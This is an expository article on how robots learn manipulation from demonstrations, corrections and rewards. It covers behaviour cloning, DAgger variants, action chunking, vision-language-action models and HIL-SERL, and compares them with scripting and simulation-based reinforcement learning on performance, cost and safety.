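An algorithm has to turn a recording of somebody pressing a soap pump into a policy, a rule that also works when the pump stands somewhere else. The robot can learn to predict the teacher's actions from the recording alone, the teacher can correct the robot's own attempts, or the robot can start from the teaching and then practise for a reward. These methods differ a lot in how much of the teacher's time and attention they need.

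### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats a demonstration as a list of questions with answers. Each recorded state sᵢ is a question, and the teacher's action aᵢ is the answer. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to make the teacher's actions as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

L(θ) = − Σ ln π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over all the recorded steps. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01, so confident mistakes count most. For continuous actions such as a wrist angle, the policy often predicts a bell curve of fixed width. Minimising the loss is then equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the predicted action and the teacher's, as Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*.

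The teacher's work ends with the last demonstration, and engineers can then train the policy with the same tools they use for image classifiers. But those tools are built on the assumption that the policy will receive the same kind of inputs in use as in training. That assumption may not hold for a robot, because its mistakes change what it sees next, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph a classifier gets next.

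*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a mathematical example by Kääriäinen that works like this one. A robot sets out 100 cups with their handles pointing alternately left and right, choosing each direction by looking at the previous cup. When the previous cup is correct, the robot gets the next one wrong once in a thousand times. But after a wrong handle, the following ones are wrong too, until a second mistake restores the pattern. On average, 4.7 of the 100 handles end up wrong, compared with 0.1 for a robot whose mistakes didn't spread.

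Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get in general. Let ε be the probability of a mistake per step in the states the teacher visited, and let each step cost at most 1. Over T steps, the cloned policy's expected cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most

T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and T = 100 steps, this is 100² × 0.001 = 10. T is squared because there are T chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps.

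Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where the teacher had never been, and often got stuck there. In a racing game, a person demonstrated the steering. The cloned driver kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the person added, because the laps were similar and rarely showed the person recovering from a mistake.

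### Correcting the robot in its own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the teacher's answers in the states that the robot itself reaches:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy, mistakes included, and records the states it visits.
3. The teacher gives the right action for each of those states.
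4. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in tests.

In the racing game, with one lap per round, the driver stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

If the policy makes mistakes at a rate of ε in its own states, its extra cost is at most

uTε

where u is the most that a single mistake can cost if the teacher acts from then on. When mistakes are cheap to recover from, u is about 1, and the same numbers as before give 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for cloning. When a mistake is like dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

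This comparison is somewhat generous to DAgger because the two error rates cover different states. A policy that errs once in a thousand steps on the teacher's path may err far more often in the states its own mistakes lead to, where it must also know how to recover. DAgger guarantees only that, after enough rounds, one of its policies does nearly as well as the best single policy could have done on all the states collected. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T.

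DAgger is also hard for a human teacher. A 30-second attempt at 20 commands a second has 600 states to label. A planning program can label them easily, but a person has to say how they would have moved the arm at each moment while the robot continues its mistake, so they never see what their own commands would have done.

### Letting the teacher choose when to step in

In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the person makes that decision. They watch the robot work, take over when it is about to go wrong, and hand back control once it is safe. The policy then learns from what the person did. This is much more natural than labelling states, because the person steers the robot and sees the effect at once. But they have to pay constant attention and react quickly, and the robot learns nothing from mistakes they miss. Celemin and colleagues add that the teacher has to adapt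 to a learner whose behaviour keeps changing.

A person who can't steer the robot can still teach it by rating its actions. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, the robot learns a function H(s, a) that predicts how the person would rate action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the predictions are +0.7 for lowering a cup slowly and −0.4 for lowering it fast, the robot lowers it slowly. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up future ratings, on the assumption that the person already considered an action's consequences when rating it. The teacher only has to press a button, but must keep rating actions, and the robot learns less from each press than it would with COACH.

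In 2021, Chisari and colleagues combined takeovers with evaluations in a system called CEILing. The policy starts from ten demonstrations and keeps training while the robot works. Each step has a weight q in the loss −q ln π(a | s). The weight is 1 if the teacher does nothing and 0 after they press a button to mark the behaviour as bad. For corrected steps, it is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. If the teacher has corrected 1,500 of 10,000 steps, each correction counts 8,500 / 1,500 ≈ 5.7 times as much as an ordinary step, so the corrections together influence the policy as much as all the other steps.

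Chisari and colleagues had twelve people teach a simulated arm tasks such as closing a microwave and unplugging a charger, after five minutes each to get used to the controls. They also tested a real arm on tasks such as picking up a cube. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over four tasks in each setting.

| Method | What the teacher does | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
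| Cloning | Gives 10 demonstrations | 37.8 | Not tested |
| Cloning | Gives 100 demonstrations | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| Evaluation only | Marks behaviour as good or bad | 49.0 | Not tested |
| HG-DAgger | Takes over; the robot's own steps are left out of training | 72.8 | 77.0 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Takes over; the robot's own steps stay in | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| CEILing | Takes over, or marks behaviour as bad | 91.8 | 88.5 |

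In simulation, HG-DAgger did no better than learning from 100 demonstrations. Methods that also learned from the robot's own good movements did better, so some of the benefit of interactive teaching comes from that extra data rather than the corrections. Evaluation alone was the weakest form of interaction, partly because people pressed the evaluation button slightly too early or too late.

On the real arm, training with CEILing took 18 to 41 minutes, including putting objects back. The teacher corrected only 3 to 16 per cent of the steps but had to watch all of them. The tasks were simple by today's standards, and the policy was a small network that started with no knowledge of images, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The ranking of the kinds of feedback will probably stay valid for longer.

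### Newer theory

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the main theoretical argument for interactive teaching. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning often performs better than the bound suggests.

Imagine that the teacher and the robot start from the same state. Until they first disagree about an action, they visit exactly the same states. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether the teacher or the robot is in control, and training on the teacher's recordings can make it small. The robot's expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by R, the largest possible total reward. Using the logarithmic loss above and n demonstrations, Foster and colleagues prove that

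J(teacher) − J(robot) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, a risk of 5 per cent and one point for success, the right-hand side is 140 / n. So 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the teacher's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. A longer task offers more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration of it also contains more evidence about what the teacher would do. The old bound is still correct, but the error rate ε in it falls as T rises.

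The result assumes that the teacher always does the same thing in the same state, that the candidate policies include the teacher's, and that their number doesn't grow with the length of the task. The last condition is plausible when one network controls every step, as in nearly all robots. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on cloning in every case. When they tested cloning on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the losses didn't grow with the length of the task.

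When the teacher is inconsistent, as human teachers are, the worst-case loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. Interaction with the teacher doesn't remove this difficulty in general, though Foster and colleagues accept that it may help in practice for reasons their assumptions are too coarse to capture, such as better exploration.

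The more serious problem for robots is that counting disagreements works for moves in a game but hardly for an arm. A predicted joint angle never matches the teacher's exactly, so the two disagree at the first step, and the outcome depends on whether small differences stay small. Suppose the gripper goes 0.1 millimetres off course at every step, while the arm's controller removes a tenth of any existing deviation. The gripper is then never more than a millimetre off. But if each step enlarges the deviation by a tenth, a single 0.1-millimetre error grows to 1.4 metres in 100 steps.

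Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that cloning can make a stable system unstable. They construct two stable systems, each with its own teacher, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system the robot is in. A smooth policy without randomness can't imitate the teacher well and also keep both systems stable, so in one of them its error grows exponentially with the number of steps. When they simulated a system of this kind, sending no commands worked better in the end than any of the learned policies.

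This applies to every algorithm that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice. It is a worst case, though, and a task like putting a cup in a rack may not resemble it. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that a policy can avoid the problem by choosing several actions at once, or by being random in a way that depends on the state, as diffusion policies are. Demonstrations that spread out widely around the usual path also solve it, even for ordinary cloning. Without such data, interaction is the only solution for a system that is unstable by itself.

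Demonstrations can cover a wider range of situations without the teacher taking part in every round of training. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), adding random noise to the teacher's actions can in theory replace repeatedly querying the teacher. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the recording then shows how the teacher brings it back. Pomerleau's shifted road images served the same purpose in 1990. Adding noise is less suitable for tasks where a small disturbance can cause a failure, such as carrying a full glass.

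Together, these results give good reason to correct a robot live when small errors grow and the recordings don't show how to recover from them. The length of the task is a much weaker reason.

### Predicting several actions at once

Most current policies predict a chunk of perhaps 10 to 50 actions from one observation of the scene, and carry out some or all of them before the next observation. A 100-step task carried out in chunks of ten takes ten decisions instead of 100. Researchers have often credited the success of chunking to this reduction, since it gives errors fewer chances to compound.

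*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with delayed policies. A delayed policy makes a new decision at every step, like a conventional one, but bases it on camera images from several steps earlier. The table gives percentage success rates for simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In the last column, a chunking network chose only one action at a time, with a random delay.

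| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tasks from the Libero benchmark | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Ten more Libero tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Putting a square nut on a rod | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Hanging a tool on a frame | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunks, or better, without reducing the number of decisions. This is partly because people pause. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators moved down to the handle, stopped for several steps and then pulled. A policy that sees only the present can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, but it could tell from an older picture in which the arm is still moving down. The older picture also looks more like the demonstrations, because the robot's errors had had less time to build up when it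 was taken.

The delay didn't explain everything, as the tool-hanging task shows. Lazzati and colleagues argue that a chunking network also benefits from learning to predict each action from many different earlier moments, because the errors of these predictions partly cancel out. Choosing the delay at random uses all of these predictions, and it brought the success rate close to that of chunking. The researchers found the same pattern on real robots.

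They also calculated how fast errors can compound in the worst case. Over T steps, the error can grow by a factor of about 2ᵀ with one action at a time, and about (k + 1)^(T/k) with chunks of k actions or a delay of k steps. For T = 100 and k = 10, these factors are roughly 10³⁰ and 26 billion, both too large to be useful guarantees. For arms whose commands specify a position directly, the factors are much smaller, about T² = 10,000 with single actions and T²/k = 1,000 with chunks or a delay.

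Chunking makes the robot slower to react. If it executes a chunk of 30 actions at 30 actions per second, it acts for a second without using new camera images, and a cup can slip out of the gripper in that time. Engineers therefore often have the robot execute only the beginning of each chunk.

### Vision-language-action models

The largest robot policies also learn mainly by behaviour cloning, in stages:

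1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can recognise a cup and understand an instruction.
2. They add a part that outputs motions and train the model on demonstrations from many robots and tasks. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of them for π0.
3. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the particular job, often a hundred or so.

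The answer that the model learns to give is usually a chunk of actions, and many models learn it by flow matching. For each recorded chunk a, the training program draws random noise z and a number m between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x = m a + (1 − m) z

The network takes x, m, the camera images and the instruction, and outputs a direction v. The loss is the squared distance between v and a − z, the direction from the noise to the teacher's motion. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps until it reaches a motion. As an example with a single number, suppose the teacher moved 4 centimetres, the noise is −2 and m is 0.5. Then x is 1 and the correct direction is 6, and following it for the remaining half gives 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.

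Li and colleagues tested three of these models on plugging a graphics card into a motherboard, which helps show whether large collections of demonstrations make live correction unnecessary. Each model learned from 125 demonstrations of the task and then went through three rounds of correction. Each round had about 120 attempts, during which a person could take over with a 3D mouse. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

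| Model | After demonstrations | After three rounds, copying every action | After three rounds, weighting the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0 | 63 | 92 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 14 | 35 |
| π0.5 | 3 | 55 | 93 |

The middle column is a version of DAgger that copies the person's corrections and the robot's own movements alike, including the mistakes that made the person step in. Li and colleagues' method tries to leave the mistakes out. It links moments from different attempts that look alike, finds the shortest route from each moment to a success, and checks whether each chunk of actions shortened that route. A chunk that leads backwards gets a weight of zero. One that advances the task by a fraction Δ gets

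1 + 0.5 tanh(20Δ)

so a chunk that completes 3 per cent of the task counts 1.27 times. The robot can then learn from the good parts of failed attempts and ignore the fumbling in successful ones.

Even π0.5, with all its prior robot training, almost always failed at this job before people corrected it. But Li and colleagues didn't compare the corrections with a similar number of extra demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The job also requires unusual precision. On most of the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues' much smaller policies reached about 90 per cent success or more with 50 demonstrations per task and no corrections.

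Large collections of demonstrations probably do reduce the need for correction in everyday handling, where an error of a centimetre doesn't matter. If they include fumbles and recoveries, they also provide some of the spread that Simchowitz and colleagues' theory calls for. They help less with the last millimetre of inserting a connector, because the errors there depend on the particular robot and policy, so nobody could have recorded them in advance.

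### Practice after teaching

A robot that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's hesitations. Practising for a reward can remove them. HIL-SERL, the system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combines practice with both demonstrations and corrections:

1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. These examples train the small network that supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
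2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. It learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, by moving each estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Half of the data in each update comes from the store of demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice.
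4. The person watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck, often at first and less as it improves.

HG-DAgger would train the robot to repeat the human's corrections, while HIL-SERL uses them only as evidence of what leads to success. Because HIL-SERL discounts later rewards, the robot has a reason to replace a slow human movement with a quicker one of its own. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task, especially early in training, because the robot would overestimate how promising its position was before the human took over.

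They compared HIL-SERL with cloning from the same amount of human data. These are five of the tasks.

| Task | Training, hours | Success with cloning, % | Success with HIL-SERL, % | Seconds per attempt, cloning | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 100 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 100 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
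| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 100 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | 100 | Not given | Not given |

Across twelve tasks, average success rose from 49.7 to 100 per cent, and the average time fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. The paper's summary gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt took six. The researchers gave no live corrections for the Jenga task, since nobody could usefully interrupt a whip in mid-air. Thirty demonstrations and practice were enough, so correction isn't essential for every task, though Luo and colleagues found it crucial for the difficult ones. Each policy did only the job it had practised, at the same workstation, so the perfect scores are little evidence that it would work somewhere unfamiliar, such as a stranger's kitchen.

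In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a vision-language-action model and called the result π*0.6. People provide the demonstrations the model first learns from, take over when it makes a mistake on the new job, and label each attempt as a success or a failure. From these labels, a second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. An action counts as good if it brings success closer than the network predicted, and human corrections always count as good.

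The main model then trains on all the data, with "good" or "bad" as an additional input. In use, the robot always sets this input to "good". This lets it learn from its failures without repeating them. The training method is much like cloning and is easier to apply to a very large model than HIL-SERL's. According to the company, the approach more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These figures combine the effects of practice and correction, so they don't show how much the live teacher contributed.

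Successors from 2026 are designed to make better use of the teacher's time. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations and uses corrections to shape the robot's value estimates around the actions a person chose. Its tests on five real tasks, including long jobs with soft objects, measure both how often the robot succeeds and how often the person has to intervene. Other systems fine-tune vision-language-action models this way, including ConRFT, which combines cloning with a learned Q function.

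*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises such systems for using reinforcement learning for a whole task, and proposes dividing the task into stages. At the dish rack, a planner could carry the cup across the counter, and the robot would practise only the last few centimetres between the prongs. The teacher would then have to watch only the part where corrections are likely to matter.

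## When to choose a script, a reward function or a teacher

Legged robots mostly learn to walk by trial and error in simulation, using rewards that engineers write, while robot arms and hands mostly learn from demonstrations. The company Figure has used both methods on its humanoids, rewards for walking and teleoperated demonstrations for handling objects, so the choice seems to depend more on the task than on the engineers' preferences.

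### Why robots practise walking and copy handling

To simulate walking, a company has to model one robot, which it built itself, and ground that mostly stays still. To simulate housework, it also has to model every cup, towel and bin bag. Contact makes this harder. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) describes manipulation as discontinuous, because the physics changes whenever the robot touches something or lets go. A tiny difference in position can then change the outcome. For example, a cup two millimetres further left may land on a prong of the dish rack instead of between two. Walking also involves contact, but a robot that places one foot badly can often recover with the next step.

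Success is also easier to measure in walking, since the robot's sensors record its speed and tilt, whereas a reward for folding a shirt needs a camera and a way to judge the image. Demonstrating is easier in manipulation, because people can steer a gripper to a cup but can't control the twelve leg joints of a four-legged robot fast enough to keep it upright. Falls also damage legged robots, which gives engineers a good reason to let them fall in a simulator instead. An arm that misses a cup can usually try again, so a person can stand beside the real robot and teach it.

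The choice also depends on how precisely the robot must move. According to *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026), researchers typically use reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to program but don't require precise movements, whereas inserting one part into another does.

In October 2026, *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) reported an exception to this pattern. A simulated robot arm was trained on a standard assembly board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has 20 jobs, such as inserting pegs and electrical connectors, meshing gears and threading nuts onto bolts. The arm got one point when a part was within a millimetre of its final position, nothing for partial progress, and a small penalty for violent movements. One policy learned all 20 jobs without any demonstrations and succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time.

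Rajeswaran and colleagues' simulated hand had mostly learned nothing from a reward for success alone, because it never succeeded by chance. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by starting each attempt from a large store of situations. In some, the part lay on the table. In others, the gripper already held it, or it was half assembled. The program chose starting situation i with a probability proportional to

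ε + √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the arm's recent success rate from there and ε is a small constant that keeps every situation in use. A situation with a success rate of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.5, and one with a rate of 0.99 gets about 0.1, so the arm spends most of its time on what it can half do. These starting points do some of the work of a demonstration. A simulator can put a nut halfway down a bolt at no cost, but with a real robot somebody would have to do it thousands of times.

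When the researchers added partial rewards for approaching and aligning the part, the shared policy's success rate fell to 17.8 per cent. Training on all the jobs together also helped. Training the shared policy took 410 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours), while 20 separate policies took 16,100 GPU-hours and had an average success rate of 81.4 per cent. The shared policy also learned tricks that few people would think of demonstrating. It drops a peg held by the middle and picks it up again near one end, and it threads a small nut by repeatedly tapping one side.

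Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the policy on a real arm, where cameras and motors add errors. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes the simulator, reports that policies trained in simulation on some of the board's jobs have already worked on real robots, so the result may be closer to practice than it sounds. Walking has exceptions too, since a company that wants a natural gait needs recordings of people.

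### Where the routes have met

Drone racing offers a clean test of reinforcement learning against careful engineering. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two forms of optimal control, in which engineers write down the drone's equations of motion and a solver computes the commands. One system spent hours computing the fastest possible trajectory and then followed it. The other followed a path through the gates and set its own timing. All three methods used the same simplified model of the drone. The researchers tested them in simulation from 50 starting positions, with that model and with a more realistic one, and then on a real drone. The table gives lap times and success rates.

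| Drone | Following a planned trajectory | Following a path | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulated, realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planned trajectory was the fastest under the conditions it was planned for, but on the real drone it caused a crash immediately after take-off. Engineers had earlier made both optimal-control systems reliable by slowing them to 6.12 and 5.8 seconds a lap.

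Song, Romero and colleagues then asked why learning had won. They gave reinforcement learning the same objective as the first system, staying close to the planned trajectory, and it followed the trajectory less accurately than the conventional controller did. So it isn't a better optimiser. Its advantage came from a reward that the conventional methods cannot optimise:

r = (distance to the next gate before the step) − (distance after it) − 0.01 × (rate of turning)

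with 10 points added for finishing and 10 taken away for a crash. A drone that gets 0.3 metres closer while turning at 3 radians per second earns 0.27. A planned trajectory specifies where the drone should be at every instant, so a drone that falls behind has to rush or cut a corner. With the progress reward, it can take any line that works from where it is. *Race to Recovery* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has since become the strongest approach in car racing and drifting as well.

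Copying and reward-based learning can also compete on the same recordings. In offline reinforcement learning, the robot has a fixed set of recorded attempts with rewards attached and cannot practise. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, prove limits on how much reward each method can lose. If a whole attempt is worth at most one point, and constants and logarithms are left out, the limits are

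cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

S is the number of states, H the effective length of the task and N the number of recorded steps. C measures how well the recordings cover the best behaviour, and it is 1 if they show exactly that. With 1,000 states, a length of 100, ten million recorded steps and perfect recordings (C = 1), the limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. If C rises to 1.01, cloning's limit jumps to 0.51, while the limit for offline reinforcement learning stays at 0.11. More recordings would not help the cloned policy much, because N doesn't appear in the first term of its limit. These limits describe the worst case, but they show how sensitive cloning can be to flaws in the data.

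Rewards also help when only a few moments of a task are critical. A gripper can approach a cup in many ways, and the reward scores them equally. A cloned policy is trained to match the teacher throughout the approach, although precision matters only at the grasp.

In simulated tests, the results depended on who gave the demonstrations and how carefully the researchers tuned the algorithm. The table shows the scores as percentages.

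| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | Offline RL, untuned | Offline RL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | Program | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Close, open, then grasp | Program | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Hammering a nail | Person | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Opening a door | Person | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Turning a pen | Person | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

Cloning and offline reinforcement learning performed about equally well on human demonstrations after tuning, though cloning was ahead before it. The gap was largest when Kumar and colleagues replaced the good demonstrations with an equal amount of data from a clumsier program, including its failures. Offline reinforcement learning then scored 92.4 per cent on the first task. A team with a modest set of good human demonstrations can therefore start by copying them, while rewards are more useful to a team with a large collection of mixed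 attempts, each marked as a success or a failure.

For real-world manipulation, the most useful recent comparison is between planning and teaching. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no robot training data. Ready-made networks estimate distances and possible grasps from one stereo picture, and a vision-language model turns the instruction into a goal such as "crackers on tray". A planner written by engineers then searches for a sequence of movements that achieves the goal without collisions, and the arm carries it out without the system taking another picture. The paper compares this system with a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of robot.

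TiPToP succeeded in 98 of 165 trials and π0.5 in 55. On real robots in the developers' own laboratory, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 9. On real robots at another university, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 and π0.5 in 27, which is probably a fairer measure of the gap.

The results by type of task are more informative than the total. When the robot had to move one object, π0.5 did slightly better, with 27 successes out of 40 to TiPToP's 22. On tasks with several steps, TiPToP led by 23 successes to 6. TiPToP failed all ten simulated attempts to put a banana in a bin, because it modelled the banana as a shape without a hollow side. It also couldn't retry when an object slipped, whereas π0.5 could. Demonstrations are most useful when they come from the place where the robot will work. On a large simulated benchmark, the best policies trained on data from the same family of simulators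 scored 60.1 per cent, while TiPToP scored 46.1.

Plug insertion has the longest record of direct comparisons between these methods. For *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2021), Luo, Sushkov and colleagues hired two robotics firms to script the insertion of three connectors from the NIST board. The scripted arm pressed the plug against the board with a constant force and moved it in a spiral until it dropped into the socket. This worked, but the firms had to tune the script for each connector. The researchers' own robot started from demonstrations, practised with a reward function and received about ten live corrections. It succeeded in 13,069 of 13,096 trials and coped with much larger errors in the socket's position than the scripts did. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations solved none of the tasks. Five years later,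 Zhang and colleagues' simulated arm learned to insert the same three kinds of connector without a teacher, so demonstrations had been needed partly because a real robot could make only a limited number of attempts.

### What each route costs as the task varies

None of these studies priced the work. The example below uses invented but plausible prices for a robot that has to handle n variants of a part. An engineer costs $100 an hour, a teacher $20 and a GPU $2.50.

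| Route | To get started | For each variant |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 40 engineer hours: $4,000 | 10 engineer hours: $1,000 |
| Reward | 200 engineer hours for a simulator and a reward: $20,000 | 2 engineer hours and 20 GPU-hours: $250 |
| Teacher | 80 engineer hours for recording and training equipment: $8,000 | 10 teacher hours, 2 engineer hours and $100 of computing: $500 |

The 20 GPU-hours match what Zhang and colleagues' shared policy used per job. The cost of adding a variant is realistic for teaching too, since *MotorMind* (2026) reports that a new setting commonly requires new demonstrations and more training. The totals are then

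script: 4,000 + 1,000n

reward: 20,000 + 250n

teacher: 8,000 + 500n

| Variants | Script | Reward | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $20,250 | $8,500 |
| 8 | $12,000 | $22,000 | $12,000 |
| 20 | $24,000 | $25,000 | $18,000 |
| 48 | $52,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| 200 | $204,000 | $70,000 | $108,000 |

A script costs the least for up to eight variants, teaching for nine to 48, and a reward function for more than 48. Teaching adds a small expense for every variant, so with enough variants it costs more than the simulator a reward function needs, which is a large but one-time expense.

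Small changes in the assumptions can rule out one of the methods. If a coding agent cuts the programming from ten engineer hours per variant to three, the script costs $4,000 + $300n for n variants. Teaching is then never the cheapest, and the reward function becomes cheaper than the script only at 320 variants. If only an engineer can give the demonstrations, teaching costs $1,300 per variant, which makes it more expensive than the original script at any number of variants. If the part is a cable or cloth that nobody can simulate, the robot has to practise on real ones with a person nearby, and the reward function no longer has a low cost per variant.

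The case for teaching is strongest if the policy generalises. If the robot can handle new variants without further demonstrations after the first 20, teaching costs $18,000 however many variants follow, which is less than the start-up cost of the reward function. Companies that collect hundreds of thousands of hours of demonstrations are in effect betting that their policies will generalise in this way.

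### Tracing faults and proving safety

If a scripted arm releases a cup too early, an engineer can find the rule that opened the gripper, change it and test the change. The engineer can also read the program before the robot moves and check, for example, that no command lets the arm leave its work area. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) points out that industrial robots have traditionally run such programs. Force control and safe, stable contact are among the hardest things to achieve with learned policies.

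Much of this advantage comes from dividing the system into parts, and it remains even when some of those parts are learned. Shen, Kumar and colleagues ran TiPToP through another 173 trials and traced each of its 55 failures to a cause. Bad grasps caused 31, wrong object shapes 13, the vision-language model six and the planner five. They could then replace the part that estimated shapes without changing the others. A policy that maps pictures directly to movements has no separate parts to replace. Engineers can sometimes trace a fault to particular demonstrations, but after retraining they have to test everything again, because the new policy may behave differently in situations the old one handled well.

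Very low failure rates are hard to confirm by testing. If a robot completes N independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Luo, Sushkov and colleagues hoped to test next for a failure rate below one in 100,000 attempts. Showing that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. At ten seconds each, the trials would run for 35 days without a break, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the policy.

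Safety certification is a narrower problem than reliability. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force. Engineers can build these separately from the program that chooses the robot's movements, so a learned policy can run within limits it cannot change. These limits keep the arm from hitting a person hard, but they don't keep it from putting a knife in the rack point up.

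One argument for learned policies is that a readable program can still be wrong about the world. Anyone could have inspected the equations behind the racing drone's planned trajectory, but the drone crashed at once because the equations didn't match how the real machine flew. The learned policy was much harder to read but finished 85 per cent of its runs. For a robot that works among varied objects, thousands of recorded trials may be better evidence than a program whose every line looks right. Where the surroundings are fixed, a buyer can have both the readable program and the trials, so the script keeps its advantage.

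### Scripting part of the task and teaching the rest

Most tasks have both predictable and unpredictable parts. Kroemer and colleagues point out that manipulation divides naturally into smaller skills, so engineers can supply some of them and let the robot learn the others. For tasks that involve contact, *A local-first hybrid trust-region and particle-swarm method with adaptive subspace modeling* (2026) distinguishes three ways to add learning. The robot can learn the movements, learn corrections to a controller that engineers built, or learn only that controller's settings, such as how stiffly the arm resists a push.

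With corrections, the command might be

command = script's command + learned correction, limited to 5 millimetres

If the learned part fails at the dish rack, the cup is at most 5 millimetres from where the script would have put it. An engineer can choose that limit without understanding the network. With a 5-millimetre limit, however, the robot cannot recover if the script is wrong by a centimetre.

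A robot can also switch between methods during a task. Shen, Kumar and colleagues suggest that a taught policy could open a drawer, TiPToP could plan how to pack it, and the policy could then close it. This would use each method where it did better in their tests. Someone would have to specify when each skill is safe to start, and a policy trained only on closed drawers may behave badly if the planner starts it on a half-open one.

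Splitting the task between a planner and a controller was the weakness in the drone races, because the planner passed on a trajectory that the real drone couldn't fly and the controller had no way to choose another. A single policy is better in the middle of a fast turn. Splitting a task does less harm when the robot can stop and look, as it can while holding a cup above a rack.

### Ninety-six per cent on a production line

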